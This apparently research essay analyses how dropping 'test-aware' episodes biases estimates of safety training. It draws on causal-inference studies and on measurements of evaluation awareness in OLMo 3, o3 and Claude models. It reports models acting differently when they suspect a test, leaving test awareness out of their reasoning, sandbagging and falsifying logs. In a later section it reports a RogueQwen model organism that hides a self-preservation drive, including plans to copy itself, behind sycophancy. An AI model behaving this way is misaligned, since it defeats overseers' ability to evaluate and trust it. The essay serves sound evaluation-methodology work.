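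Awareness is a collider here because training and scenario features both affect it, so keeping only unaware episodes makes training correlated with those features. The tempting prompts that the model recognises as tests only after training make up 37.5% of the untrained model's remaining episodes and none of the trained model's. Training therefore appears to affect misbehaviour along the path T → A ← U → Y, where T is training, A is awareness, U is the scenario features and Y is misbehaviour.

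That path does not include the arrow from awareness to misbehaviour. Suppose that recognising a test does not affect either model's behaviour, and that each model misbehaves on 50% of both the newly aware and the always-aware prompts. Both models then misbehave on 50 + 150 + 100 = 300 of the 1,000 prompts, and the comparison over all episodes correctly shows no effect. The unaware-only comparison still shows a fall from 25% to 10%, because the numbers for unaware episodes are unchanged.

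A laboratory cannot defend the comparison by showing that awareness of being tested doesn't change how its models behave. The bias would remain as long as some feature of the prompts affected both awareness and behaviour. That evidence would also remove the reason for dropping the aware episodes, since none of the total effect of training would come from changes in awareness.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres make the same point in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with an imaginary civics class. The class raises pupils' interest in politics, but neither the class nor the interest affects whether they later vote. Richer pupils are more likely to become interested and more likely to vote. Pupils who took the class and still have little interest are therefore disproportionately poor, while uninterested pupils who did not take it are more mixed in wealth. Comparing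 only the uninterested pupils would suggest that the class reduced voting.

Shared causes also complicate comparisons within one model. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, split runs by whether the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and found somewhat less bias in the runs where it did. The split alone cannot show whether recognizing the evaluation reduced the bias or some other feature of those runs affected both recognition and bias.

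### When the comparison has the wrong sign

Composition bias can also hide an improvement. Suppose that, with the same shares of never-aware, newly aware and always-aware prompts, the prompts recognisable as tests are crude and rarely elicit misbehaviour. When unaware, the untrained model misbehaves on 40% of the never-aware prompts and only 5% of the newly aware ones. Training reduces both unaware rates by a quarter, to 30% and 3.75%.

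The untrained model's unaware episodes include both kinds of prompt, so its rate is (0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.8 = 26.9%. The trained model's unaware episodes all come from never-aware prompts, so its rate is 30%. Training made the model 10 points better on the never-aware prompts, from 40% to 30%, but the laboratory would conclude that it made an unaware model 3.1 points worse. The composition bias is 40 − 26.9 = +13.1 points.

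Here too, dropping the aware episodes makes the laboratory's estimate worse. If both models misbehave in 2% of their aware episodes, misbehaviour over all episodes falls from 21.9% to 16%. This 5.9-point drop mixes the effect of training with the effect of awareness, but it has the right sign. A laboratory that relied on the unaware-only comparison might abandon a training method that worked.

The sign of an effect can change in real data too. Montgomery and colleagues showed 1,234 people recruited online a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. Some, chosen at random, also read that Donald Trump had listed her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Learning this reduced people's willingness to keep her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale.

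The participants then rated how liberal or conservative they thought Eid was. The endorsement appeared to increase support by 0.257 among those who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and to reduce it by 0.460 among the others. Both results were highly significant.

The endorsement had changed who counted as close to Eid. It made her seem almost a point more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it, averaging 4.63 and 3.65 on the scale. Some of the apparent increase may be a real effect on conservative participants, who could welcome an endorsement by Trump. But the analysis also compares conservatives who read about the endorsement with centrists who did not, and it cannot show how much of the increase comes from that difference between the groups.

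### How large the bias can be

The composition bias has a simple formula if training never removes awareness. Let p0 be the share of all episodes in which the untrained model is unaware, and p1 the share in which the trained model is unaware. The untrained model is unaware in every episode where the trained model is unaware. Never-aware episodes therefore make up p1/p0 of the untrained model's unaware episodes, and newly aware episodes make up the remaining 1 − p1/p0.

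The untrained model's rate over its unaware episodes is a weighted average of its rates in these two classes. Subtracting that average from its rate in never-aware episodes gives:

**Composition bias = (1 − p1/p0) × (untrained model's unaware rate in never-aware episodes − its unaware rate in newly aware episodes)**

In the main example this is (1 − 0.5/0.8) × (10 − 50) = 0.375 × (−40) = −15 points. In the example with the wrong sign it is 0.375 × (40 − 5) = +13.1 points.

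The laboratory knows p0 and p1 if it can label awareness accurately, but it does not directly observe which of the untrained model's unaware episodes the trained model would have recognised as tests. Two misbehaviour rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the bias in either direction cannot exceed 1 − p1/p0.

| Awareness in untrained model | Awareness in trained model | Largest possible composition bias |
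|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 40% | 33.3 points |
| 20% | 50% | 37.5 points |
| 90% | 93% | 30 points |

Awareness rises by 3 points in both the row that starts at 3% and the row that starts at 90%, but the limit is about ten times larger in the 90% row. There, the untrained model has only 100 unaware episodes in every 1,000, and the rise removes 30 of them from the trained model's group. The comparison is therefore least trustworthy on tests that models nearly always recognise, which are also the tests where a laboratory has the most reason to want it.

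These limits assume the most extreme difference between the classes. If misbehaviour in never-aware and newly aware episodes differed by 20 points, a rise in awareness from 3% to 6% would cause a bias of only 0.6 points. Even a bias at the full limit of 3.1 points would not overturn a measured improvement of 15 points, but it could account for all of an improvement from 1% to 0.5%. Many kinds of serious misbehaviour are that rare.

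Montgomery and colleagues warn that conditioning on a post-treatment variable can cause bias of any size, often with no way to put finite limits on it. The bias has a limit here because misbehaviour is a rate between 0% and 100%, and because of the assumption that training only adds awareness. That assumption may fail. Training could make a model more alert to implausible company names but less attentive to strange file paths, so that it recognises some tests it would have missed before and no longer recognises others.

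In that case, equal rates of awareness would not rule out bias. Suppose that neither model recognises 60% of the prompts as tests, both recognise 10%, only the trained model recognises another 15%, and only the untrained model recognises the remaining 15%. Each model is then aware in 25% of episodes. Suppose also that an unaware model misbehaves on 50% of the prompts that only the trained model recognises and on 10% of the others, and that training has no effect on behaviour when awareness is fixed. The untrained model's rate of misbehaviour in its unaware episodes is (0.6 × 10 + 0.15 × 50) / 0.75 = 18%, and the trained model's is 10%. The bias is therefore 8 points, although the formula with p0 and p1 gives a limit of zero.

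*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) reports results from two versions of a survey in which similar proportions of participants failed a manipulation check, a question asked after the treatment to see whether they took it in. The failure rates were 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other. Dropping everyone who failed would have removed similar proportions of the two groups but quite different people. A laboratory can look for the same problem by comparing which prompts each model recognised as tests, since models with similar recognition rates may have recognised different prompts.

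### How researchers came to make the same mistake with people

Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment are the closest human equivalent of a model that recognises a test. Montgomery and colleagues mention suspicion of a study, or guessing its purpose, among the reasons researchers drop participants after the treatment. Suspicious participants may give the answer the researcher seems to want, so removing them appears to leave the natural responses. The laboratory's reasoning is similar when it excludes episodes in which the model seems aware of being tested. But if one version of the experiment arouses more suspicion than another, the participants who remain in the two groups are no longer alike.

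Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals, published between 2012 and 2014. They found that 35 (46.7%) conditioned on variables that the treatment might have affected. Of these, 16 controlled for such a variable in a statistical model, 11 dropped cases based on one, and 8 did both. In 9 of the 75 studies, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

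The researchers classed the 35 studies by method, so the count does not show how many reached a wrong conclusion. Conditioning on a variable that the treatment might have affected does not always cause a large bias. But the count does show that professional experimenters who publish in selective journals often don't notice the problem or don't think it matters, so a laboratory that drops aware episodes would be making a common mistake.

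Aronow and colleagues identified 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped participants who had failed a manipulation check or another check after the treatment. They found these by searching for the practice, so the counts don't show what proportion of studies do it. They also repeated one survey experiment to see how dropping participants had changed the results. In the original, Americans read about a possible strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear weapon. A nuclear strike was described as 90% effective, and a conventional strike as 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the version. Participants then answered a question about whether nuclear weapons were equally, moderately more or much more effective, and the analysis left out anyone who answered incorrectly.

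Aronow and colleagues kept the responses of all 2,733 people they recruited. When they excluded people who failed the check, support for a nuclear strike rose step by step as the conventional option got worse, as in the original study. When they included everyone, support was nearly the same whether the conventional option had a 70% or a 45% chance of success. Many participants had read the moderate disadvantage as a large one and reacted accordingly, and the exclusion had removed them. The original researchers had argued that Americans' reluctance to use nuclear weapons is weak, and the complete data supported this more strongly than their own analysis, which had dropped these participants.

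The same problem has appeared in research on training language models. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write shorter answers with less formatting, then tested it on questions about social groups that gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". The trained versions named a person slightly more often than the untrained model, by an average of 0.82 points across three training runs. Among the questions the models did answer, the proportion of stereotyped answers barely changed.

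Training affected which questions the model answered, so the two proportions came from different sets of questions. For this reason, Han does not conclude from the stable proportion that training left the model's underlying stereotypes unchanged. A real change in one direction could have been offset by a change in the mix of questions in the other. Similarly, if a comparison of only unaware episodes shows no difference, training may still have improved the model's behavior when it is unaware.

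A safety laboratory can run both models on every prompt, so if it keeps the records of aware episodes, it can at least see which prompts were excluded from each group.

### When dropping aware episodes is harmless

If both models are unaware in exactly the same episodes, the composition bias is zero and the unaware-only comparison gives the effect of training in never-aware episodes. Aronow and colleagues state the equivalent condition for manipulation checks, which is that the treatment must not affect whether any participant passes. An attention check given before the treatment automatically meets this condition. A laboratory could meet it by removing suspicious-looking prompts before running either model, but not by filtering on awareness measured during the runs.

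Some stages of training may come closer to this condition than others. Heidari and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, increased evaluation awareness in the OLMo models, while later stages left it stable. Even with a stable overall level, the model may have recognised different prompts as tests at different stages.

The bias is also zero if the newly aware and never-aware prompts tempt an unaware model equally. Training can then change awareness by any amount without biasing the estimate, because the prompts that leave the trained model's unaware group are as tempting as those that remain. This condition holds if no feature of a scenario affects both how easy it is to recognise as a test and how tempting it is. It could also hold if two such features had opposite effects, but a laboratory would have no reason to expect them to cancel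 exactly.

In *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms*, Piccininni and Stensrud (2026) show that selection can be harmless even when the treatment changes who remains and other factors affect both who remains and the outcome, provided that the treatment and those factors act on selection through independent mechanisms. In their example, a few patients in a trial of plastic surgery die from a rare reaction to the anaesthetic. If susceptibility to that reaction is unrelated to general health, the surgery reduces the number of survivors without changing what kind of people they are, so comparing survivors' quality of life between the two groups is legitimate.

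For language models, the condition means that training must reduce the chance of remaining unaware by the same factor on every kind of prompt. Suppose half the prompts look plain and half look staged, and that an unaware model misbehaves on 10% of the plain prompts and 50% of the staged ones, both before and after training.

| | Plain prompts: unaware | Staged prompts: unaware | Plain share of unaware episodes | Misbehaviour in unaware episodes |
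|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 90% | 60% | 60% | 26% |
| Trained, suspicion spread evenly | 60% | 40% | 60% | 26% |
| Trained, suspicion concentrated on staged prompts | 85% | 20% | 81% | 17.6% |

In the evenly spread case, training makes the model suspicious of a third of the episodes it would otherwise have taken as real, regardless of their content. Both groups of unaware episodes keep the same mix of prompts, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. In the concentrated case, the model has learned to spot signs of staging, so staged prompts largely disappear from its unaware episodes and the comparison shows a false improvement of 8.4 points.

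A laboratory could produce something like the even case by accident if its training examples taught the model to remark, whatever the prompt, that it might be under test. The even case seems less likely if training teaches the model what tests look like, since that should affect staged prompts most. The laboratory could check whether the proportion of unaware episodes fell by the same factor across different kinds of prompt, but the fall could still vary with a feature it had not recorded.

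Even when the independent mechanisms exist, they prevent bias only when comparing unaware episodes. In the example, plain prompts account for 20% of the aware episodes without training and 40% when training spreads suspicion evenly, so comparing only aware episodes would still be misleading. Piccininni and Stensrud describe the same asymmetry in a puzzle about newborns. Babies of mothers who smoke have higher mortality overall and are more often underweight. But among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoke have lower mortality, which makes smoking look protective.

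The usual explanation is that a baby can be underweight because of the mother's smoking or something more dangerous, such as malnutrition or a birth defect. Underweight babies of non-smokers are more likely to have one of the more dangerous conditions. The paradox does not appear among babies of normal weight, and if smoking and the other causes act independently, the comparison among those babies measures a real effect. That conclusion depends on the assumed causes being right, which Piccininni and Stensrud do not test.

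## Whether the conditions for the bias hold in language models

Composition bias arises when training changes which episodes a model recognises as tests and some feature of those episodes affects both recognition and misbehaviour. Researchers have repeatedly measured changes in recognition, mostly by counting how often models mention tests in their reasoning. They have less often studied the features that affect both recognition and misbehaviour, and have rarely measured both conditions in the same experiment.

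### Awareness during the training of OLMo 3

The developers of OLMo 3 have released checkpoints from each stage of its training, so outsiders can see at which stage awareness appears. Heidari and colleagues summarise a study that traced verbalised awareness through these stages. The researchers ran each checkpoint eight times on the same 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They took 100 each from the benchmarks Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm, which tests the misuse of agents. A judge model flagged every run in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be a test.

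| Stage of training | What the model learns from | Verbalised awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large amounts of general text | About 1% at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Rises substantially |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Falls sharply |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own answers, rewarded if they pass an automatic check | Rises about 1.5 times on average |

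The rise during reinforcement learning has the best support. Heidari and colleagues measured ten checkpoints from that stage and found that the rates on the five benchmarks tended to rise and fall together. On Fortress the rate grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5. They also cite Aranguri and Bloom (2026), who found that extending only the reinforcement learning roughly doubled verbalised awareness between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. The pretraining figure is rougher, because a model at that stage has not learned to follow instructions. Even the last pretraining checkpoint completed its reasoning in the expected format in only 68% of runs.

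The training data explain part of the pattern. The researchers found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, and counted how many of the answers mention a possible test. In the fine-tuning data, 21% of the answers do, compared with 8% of the preferred answers and 1.6% of the rejected answers in the preference data. A model that learns to imitate the fine-tuning answers will probably begin to mention testing too.

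The fall during preference training is harder to explain. The researchers suggested that OLMo learned to mention tests less because most of the preferred answers don't mention them. A reader objected that preference training responds to the difference between the two answers in a pair, and the preferred answers mention tests more often than the rejected ones. If the two answers mention tests independently, about 7.9% of pairs mention them only in the preferred answer and about 1.5% only in the rejected one. Training would then push the model towards mentioning tests about five times as often as away from it, so awareness should have risen. The reader suggested that the effect might depend on the prompt, or that the preferred answers have other features that discourage such remarks. The cause remains unknown, and the study could not show whether the fall was gradual because the developers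 released only one checkpoint from this stage.

Another objection was that the judge might have changed. According to a draft in the project's code repository, GPT-5 mini, the judge, became unavailable partway through, and other models scored the base model and the pretraining checkpoints. Changing judges could by itself produce a jump in scores between pretraining and fine-tuning. One of the researchers replied that the draft was out of date and that GPT-5 mini had judged every stage in the published results.

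Heidari and colleagues took their own measurements on OLMo 3, using 1,000 prompts from an honesty test called MASK, and the results only partly agree. Fine-tuning raised awareness in both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, but preference training lowered it only in the smaller one. In the 7-billion version, the share of answers with any sign of awareness was 0.5% in the base model, 3.7% after fine-tuning, 2.5% after preference training and 3.2% at the end of training. In the 32-billion version, the shares were 0.9%, 3.4%, 3.8% and 6.1%.

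A laboratory therefore cannot assume that training can only increase a model's awareness of being tested. If training reduces awareness, the trained model's unaware group gains prompts that the untrained model had recognised as tests, and the bias changes direction. In the earlier example where training changed only awareness, comparing only unaware episodes produced a false improvement of 15 points. If the two models' patterns of awareness were swapped, the same comparison would produce a false deterioration of 15 points.

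### Before and after other training runs

The OLMo stages mix safety training with training for other purposes, and most measurements on commercial models also reflect both. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a change in the reasoning model o3 before any safety training began. During reinforcement learning meant to improve capabilities, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. If a laboratory compares two checkpoints separated by both capabilities and safety training, some of the change in awareness may not come from safety training.

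OpenAI also compared a late checkpoint of that capabilities training with the released model, after further training that included o3's alignment training. This comparison measured metagaming, which is reasoning about how a scenario is graded, rewarded or monitored from outside its own story. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness and also includes, for example, a remark that a hidden monitor might catch a forbidden action.

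| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification: will the agent falsify records that exceed a limit? | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA: will the model underperform to avoid a bad consequence? | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible Coding Task: will the agent claim to have done the impossible? | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |

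The same period of training reduced metagaming on one test, more than doubled it on another and barely changed it on the third. An average over the three would hide most of this variation. OpenAI has not yet been able to determine why metagaming fell on Log Falsification. The model may have begun to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to leave its metagaming out of its written reasoning. If it learned to leave it out, the model would still be aware of being tested in many of the episodes where it seems unaware after training.

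Awareness of being tested increased during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. To limit it in Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic left honeypots (staged scenarios in which a model could do something seriously wrong) out of the training data, according to the Opus 4.5 system card. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to about the same level during training.

Anthropic suspects that the model became more alert to possible tests partly because training taught it to think about the motives behind users' prompts, and one possible motive is to test it. If this is right, the same training can make a model both more careful and more suspicious, and removing staged scenarios from the data will not separate the two effects.

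The review post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that on one set of honeypots, Sonnet 4.5's verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. Anthropic had described these honeypots as very similar to scenarios used in training. The rate was only about 13% in Anthropic's broader automated assessment, so awareness may depend heavily on resemblance to the training data. Comparing only unaware episodes could therefore distort the estimated effect of training, because the remaining episodes would be those least like the training scenarios, where training has probably changed behaviour least.

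Verbalised awareness has also risen between some successive models and fallen between others. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, and significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that the rate fell at OpenAI, from 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Successive models differ in much more than safety training, so these figures show only that large changes occur.

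Few studies isolate a single alignment intervention. Besides the anti-scheming research mentioned earlier, Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks without verbalising any awareness of being tested. So if models verbalise awareness as often after training as before, that is weak evidence that training didn't change whether they recognise tests.

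### Causes shared by awareness and behaviour

The prompts that led OLMo to mention a test were often ones it tended to refuse. This would happen if blunt harmful requests both look like test items and are easy to recognise as harmful. Awareness was indeed lowest on Fortress, whose prompts are realistic and rich in context, and much higher on benchmarks of bare harmful requests. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports a similar association for refusals, which were 7.5 to 13.0 points more frequent on prompts labelled as evaluations than on deployment-style prompts across six models.

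Because of this overlap, the OLMo researchers compared refusal rates between aware and unaware runs within each question, rather than across all questions pooled. They used only the Fortress questions on which a checkpoint had produced both kinds of run. Suppose a model mentions a test in two of its eight runs on a question, refuses in both of those, and refuses in three of the other six. The difference for that question is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points. The wording of the question cannot account for the difference, because it is the same in all eight runs.

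The difference was modest but positive on average. It appeared to grow during reinforcement learning, though it varied widely between checkpoints, and it showed no clear trend during fine-tuning. Such noise is expected when awareness is rare. If a model mentions a test in 5% of runs on every question, only about a third of questions will have an aware run among their eight. Most of those will have just one, so the refusal rate for aware runs on such a question will usually be either 0% or 100%.

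The trend over training is also open to another form of composition bias. The set of questions that produce both kinds of run depends on the checkpoint, so the gaps at step 50 and step 2,300 may come from different questions. Holding the question fixed also doesn't remove causes that vary between runs. For example, if the model happens to notice early in its reasoning that a request is dangerous, it may become more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

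A variation on OpenAI's Sandbagging QA test provides evidence that a specific feature of a scenario affects awareness. In the standard version, the model is told that scoring above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In the other version, scoring below the same threshold will block it. OpenAI tried many definitions of evaluation awareness and found that awareness rose significantly over capabilities training only in the standard version. The threat in that version also gives the model a reason to underperform, so a single sentence in the scenario can both create the temptation and, after training, make the model more likely to think about being tested.

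*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports two other features that affected awareness in tests of open-weight models acting as agents. Awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, and it disappeared when the researchers removed system prompt instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking. Both features could easily affect behaviour as well, since a model may take an implausible opportunity less seriously and may act more cautiously when told to reflect.

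Whether a model that suspects a test complies more or less may depend on the kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks about testing that Qwen3-32B made on Fortress into those describing a test of its ability to follow instructions and those describing a test of its boundaries. Compliance was 24 to 46 points higher with remarks about ability than with remarks about boundaries. Excluding both kinds of episode as "aware" would remove some in which the model tends to comply and others in which it tends to refuse. The effect on the remaining mix would depend on which kind of suspicion training had increased.

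### Prompt format and apparent awareness

Format is another feature that could influence both the awareness label and the model's behaviour. Tests often use rigid layouts such as multiple choice, while real users mostly write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined whether probes that seem to detect evaluation awareness are in fact detecting layout. She crossed the two properties to obtain four sets of prompts:

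- standard benchmark questions, from tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic;
- evaluation prompts in free form, taken from a dataset of dialogues;
- real users' prompts in their original free form;
- real users' prompts that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

She first trained a probe in the usual way, on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to separate the benchmark questions from the free-form user prompts. She matched the lengths of these two sets so that the probe could not rely on length. On the other sets, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten user prompts as evaluation and none of the free-form evaluation prompts. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect, so the probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark.

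Devbunova then trained a probe on all four sets together, so that layout no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts and identified all of the free-form evaluation prompts. She concludes that evaluation context can be recovered from the activations if the training data separate it from format. The result for the free-form evaluation prompts is less secure than the other, because those prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise. The experiment also used only linear probes and one fairly small model.

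Even if the probe's label depends on prompt format, it creates no composition bias when the probe flags the same multiple-choice prompts for both models. Bias appears if training changes how strongly the activations reflect format and an unaware model misbehaves at different rates on multiple-choice and free-form prompts. Devbunova did not compare checkpoints, so her experiment is evidence that format influences the label, but it does not test whether training changes that influence.

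Neither of her probes flagged any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, so a laboratory using such a probe would keep all of those episodes. However, the OLMo researchers' judge found verbalised awareness on several benchmarks, including AdvBench. The two studies used different models, but their results suggest that the choice of detector may affect the size of the bias as much as the choice of training method does.

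### How large the bias is likely to be

There is strong evidence that training can change awareness, but the size of the change varies widely. If training only adds awareness, the limit derived earlier means the bias is at most 2.4 points in OLMo 3 (where awareness went from 3.8% to 6.1%), 19 points in o3 (2% to 20.6%), and 75 points in Sonnet 4.5 (20% to 80%). Only the limit for OLMo 3 is small enough to ignore next to a large effect of training.

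The evidence that awareness and misbehaviour share causes is weaker. Recognisable prompts do differ from others, but no study reports how often an untrained model, when kept unaware of the test, misbehaves on the prompts that only the trained model recognises. The bias depends on that rate, and its direction may differ between tests. In collections of harmful requests, the recognisable prompts seem to be those that models refuse anyway, so a rise in awareness would tend to make training look worse than it is. In agentic scenarios, where the temptation itself can look staged, a rise in awareness would tend to make training look better than it is.

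In OpenAI's figures for o3 on Sandbagging QA, metagaming rose by 31 points, but the bias must be small because the earlier checkpoint misbehaved in only 1.7% of runs. If metagaming counts as awareness and training never removed it, the bias is between −2.2 and +1.5 points.

Pooling this test with Log Falsification gives a very different result. Suppose a laboratory ran the two tests equally often, and misbehaviour within each test was equally common with and without metagaming. Training would then reduce misbehaviour across all runs from 48.5% to 5.8%, or by 42.7 points. Because metagaming does not affect behaviour in this calculation, training would have the same effect on an unaware model.

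If the laboratory dropped the runs with metagaming, it would see the misbehavior rate fall from 36.4% to 3.9%, or 32.5 points. Log Falsification makes up 37% of the earlier checkpoint's remaining runs but 68% of the released model's, because metagaming nearly vanished on that test and became common on the other. With the released model's mix of runs, the earlier checkpoint would have misbehaved 65.4% of the time, so the composition bias is +29 points. The laboratory knows which test each run came from, so it could remove this part of the bias by comparing the models separately on each test, but differences between the aware and unaware runs within a test would remain.

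## What an "unaware" label records

The calculations so far assumed that the laboratory knows in which episodes each model recognised the test. In practice it has only the labels from a detector, usually a judge model that reads the text, and every detector makes mistakes. Safety training can change how a model writes about tests as well as how often it recognises them. The episodes labelled "unaware" may then be mostly correct for the untrained model but include many in which the trained model recognised the test without saying so. Statisticians call this differential misclassification, meaning that the labels' error rates differ between the groups being compared.

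### An effect that comes only from the label

In this invented example, training changes neither which prompts a model recognises as tests nor how often it misbehaves. The trained and untrained models both recognise the same 400 of 1,000 prompts as tests, and each misbehaves on 5% of those and on 30% of the prompts it takes as real. When the untrained model recognises a test, it mentions the test 90% of the time. The trained model has learned to leave such remarks out and mentions the test only 30% of the time. Among the episodes where a model recognises a test, whether it mentions the test is unrelated to whether it misbehaves.

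| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unaware episodes | 600 | 600 |
| Aware but silent episodes | 40 | 280 |
| Episodes with the label "unaware" | 640 | 880 |
| Misbehaviour in those episodes | 180 + 2 = 182 (28.4%) | 180 + 14 = 194 (22.0%) |
| Misbehaviour in all 1,000 episodes | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The unaware-only comparison shows an improvement of 6.4 points, although training had no effect. Both models are truly unaware in the same 600 episodes, so the error comes entirely from the label and not from composition bias.

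Let h be the share of a model's "unaware" episodes in which it was in fact aware. Let d be the number of points by which it misbehaves more often when truly unaware than when silently aware. Each model's measured rate is then its true unaware rate minus h × d. With 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one, this gives:

**Measured comparison = true unaware-only comparison + h0 × d0 − h1 × d1**

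In the example, h0 is 40/640 (6.25%), h1 is 280/880 (31.8%) and d is 25 points for both models. The error is 1.6 − 8.0 = −6.4 points. The "true unaware-only comparison" in the formula may contain composition bias, which the label error can add to or partly offset.

The comparison could be off even if the error rates were equal. If 20% of each model's "unaware" episodes involved silent awareness, but training widened d from 10 to 25 points, the comparison would be off by (0.2 × 10) − (0.2 × 25) = −3 points.

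Training can also make a model mention tests more often, as the fine-tuning answers in OLMo 3's training data probably did. If the two models in the example swapped their habits of mentioning tests, the false improvement of 6.4 points would become a false deterioration of the same size.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Spoken and silent awareness of being tested can diverge sharply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, made by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the Institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluation contexts and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Between the two models, the rate of spontaneously mentioning being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

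A judge that reads only the text would conclude that Opus 4.6 was less aware of tests than Opus 4.5. Suppose that the answers each model gave afterwards show what it had recognised during the episode, and that each model, when asked, also identified every test it had mentioned spontaneously. Opus 4.5 would then have been silently aware in 1.7% of its "unaware" episodes (1.5 of 89.0 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 in 44% (43.2 of 97.7). If both models misbehaved in 10% of truly unaware episodes and 2% of aware ones, the misbehaviour rate measured on "unaware" episodes would fall from 9.9% for Opus 4.5 to 6.5% for Opus 4.6, even though both models behaved the same at each level of awareness.

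The limit on composition bias also depends on how awareness is measured. If awareness moves in only one direction, the limit is 8.9 points based on spontaneous mentions and 37.7 points based on answers to the question. The earlier limit of 2.4 points for OLMo 3 was based on spontaneous mentions, so it does not cover tests that the model recognised without saying so.

These are successive releases, so the figures do not isolate the effect of safety training. The question could also have led Opus 4.6 to a conclusion it had not reached while working, in which case 44% is too high. Even so, a falling rate of mentions is poor evidence that awareness is falling. Souly and colleagues, also at the Institute, treat a model's propensity to distinguish tests from deployment separately from its ability to do so.

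### Training two models to mention tests less

In one experiment, researchers deliberately changed verbalisation and checked whether behaviour changed too. They used two models that others had built to act differently when tested. The first, a version of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code when it believes it is being evaluated. The second, RogueQwen, is a version of Qwen3-32B with a hidden drive to keep itself running, which it masks with extreme sycophancy towards the user when it suspects a test.

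The researchers took samples of each model's reasoning and deleted the sentences that discussed whether the situation was a test. They then trained each model to prefer the edited reasoning to the original, using 500 pairs for the first model and 527 for RogueQwen. Each pair stopped before the answer, so the training never rewarded or punished an answer. The pairs also left out the behaviours and test cues that the researchers would later measure.

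In the type-hint model, the test behaviour disappeared along with the mentions of a test. On coding prompts with a cue that the model associated with testing, these mentions fell from 22% to about zero, and the use of type hints fell from 14% to 3%. Before the training, the model had used type hints on 6% of prompts without the cue.

RogueQwen's behaviour did not follow its reasoning. After two passes through the training pairs, mentions of a test had fallen from 99% to 67% under test conditions, while sycophancy stayed at about 86% to 89%. Among the test runs in which the reasoning treated the scenario as real, the share with sycophantic answers rose from 19% before the training to 43% after one pass and 69% after two. In some runs the model planned to copy itself elsewhere and then gave a cheerful, compliant answer.

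This group of runs also grew, from 145 to 175 and then 360. When RogueQwen's reasoning treated the scenario as a test, nearly all of its answers were sycophantic. If the original 145 runs kept their rate of 19%, and the 215 additional runs were all sycophantic ones in which only the reasoning had changed, the rate after two passes would be 67%, close to the measured 69%. The same calculation gives 33% after one pass, below the measured 43%, so relabelling may not explain the whole rise. But it could explain most of it, even if RogueQwen's answers did not change.

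RogueQwen's sycophancy would look like good behaviour to a laboratory, because it hides the persona the laboratory wants to find. Keeping only the runs in which the model seemed, from its reasoning, unaware of being tested would make the trained model look much safer than the untrained one.

The researchers take no position on which model is more like a commercial one. RogueQwen's creators trained it to be sycophantic under test even with its reasoning switched off, which may have produced a reflex that training on the reasoning could not remove. The clean result for the type-hint model could equally be an artefact of how its creators built it. The two models differ in base model, behaviour and test cue, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

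The training also caused more responses to run out of space before finishing. Their share rose from 3% to 17% in the type-hint model and from 0.2% to 12.2% in RogueQwen after two passes. The researchers excluded those responses and report that this did not affect the trends.

### Silent and spoken awareness on the same prompt

If a model mentions a test in some runs of a prompt and not in others, the runs without a mention may not be very different from the rest. Aranguri, of the AI research company Goodfire, measured how inclined a model was to mention a test, whether or not it did. At each sentence break in the model's reasoning, he calculated the probability that it would write "The user might be testing" next, and he used the highest probability in each run as that run's score.

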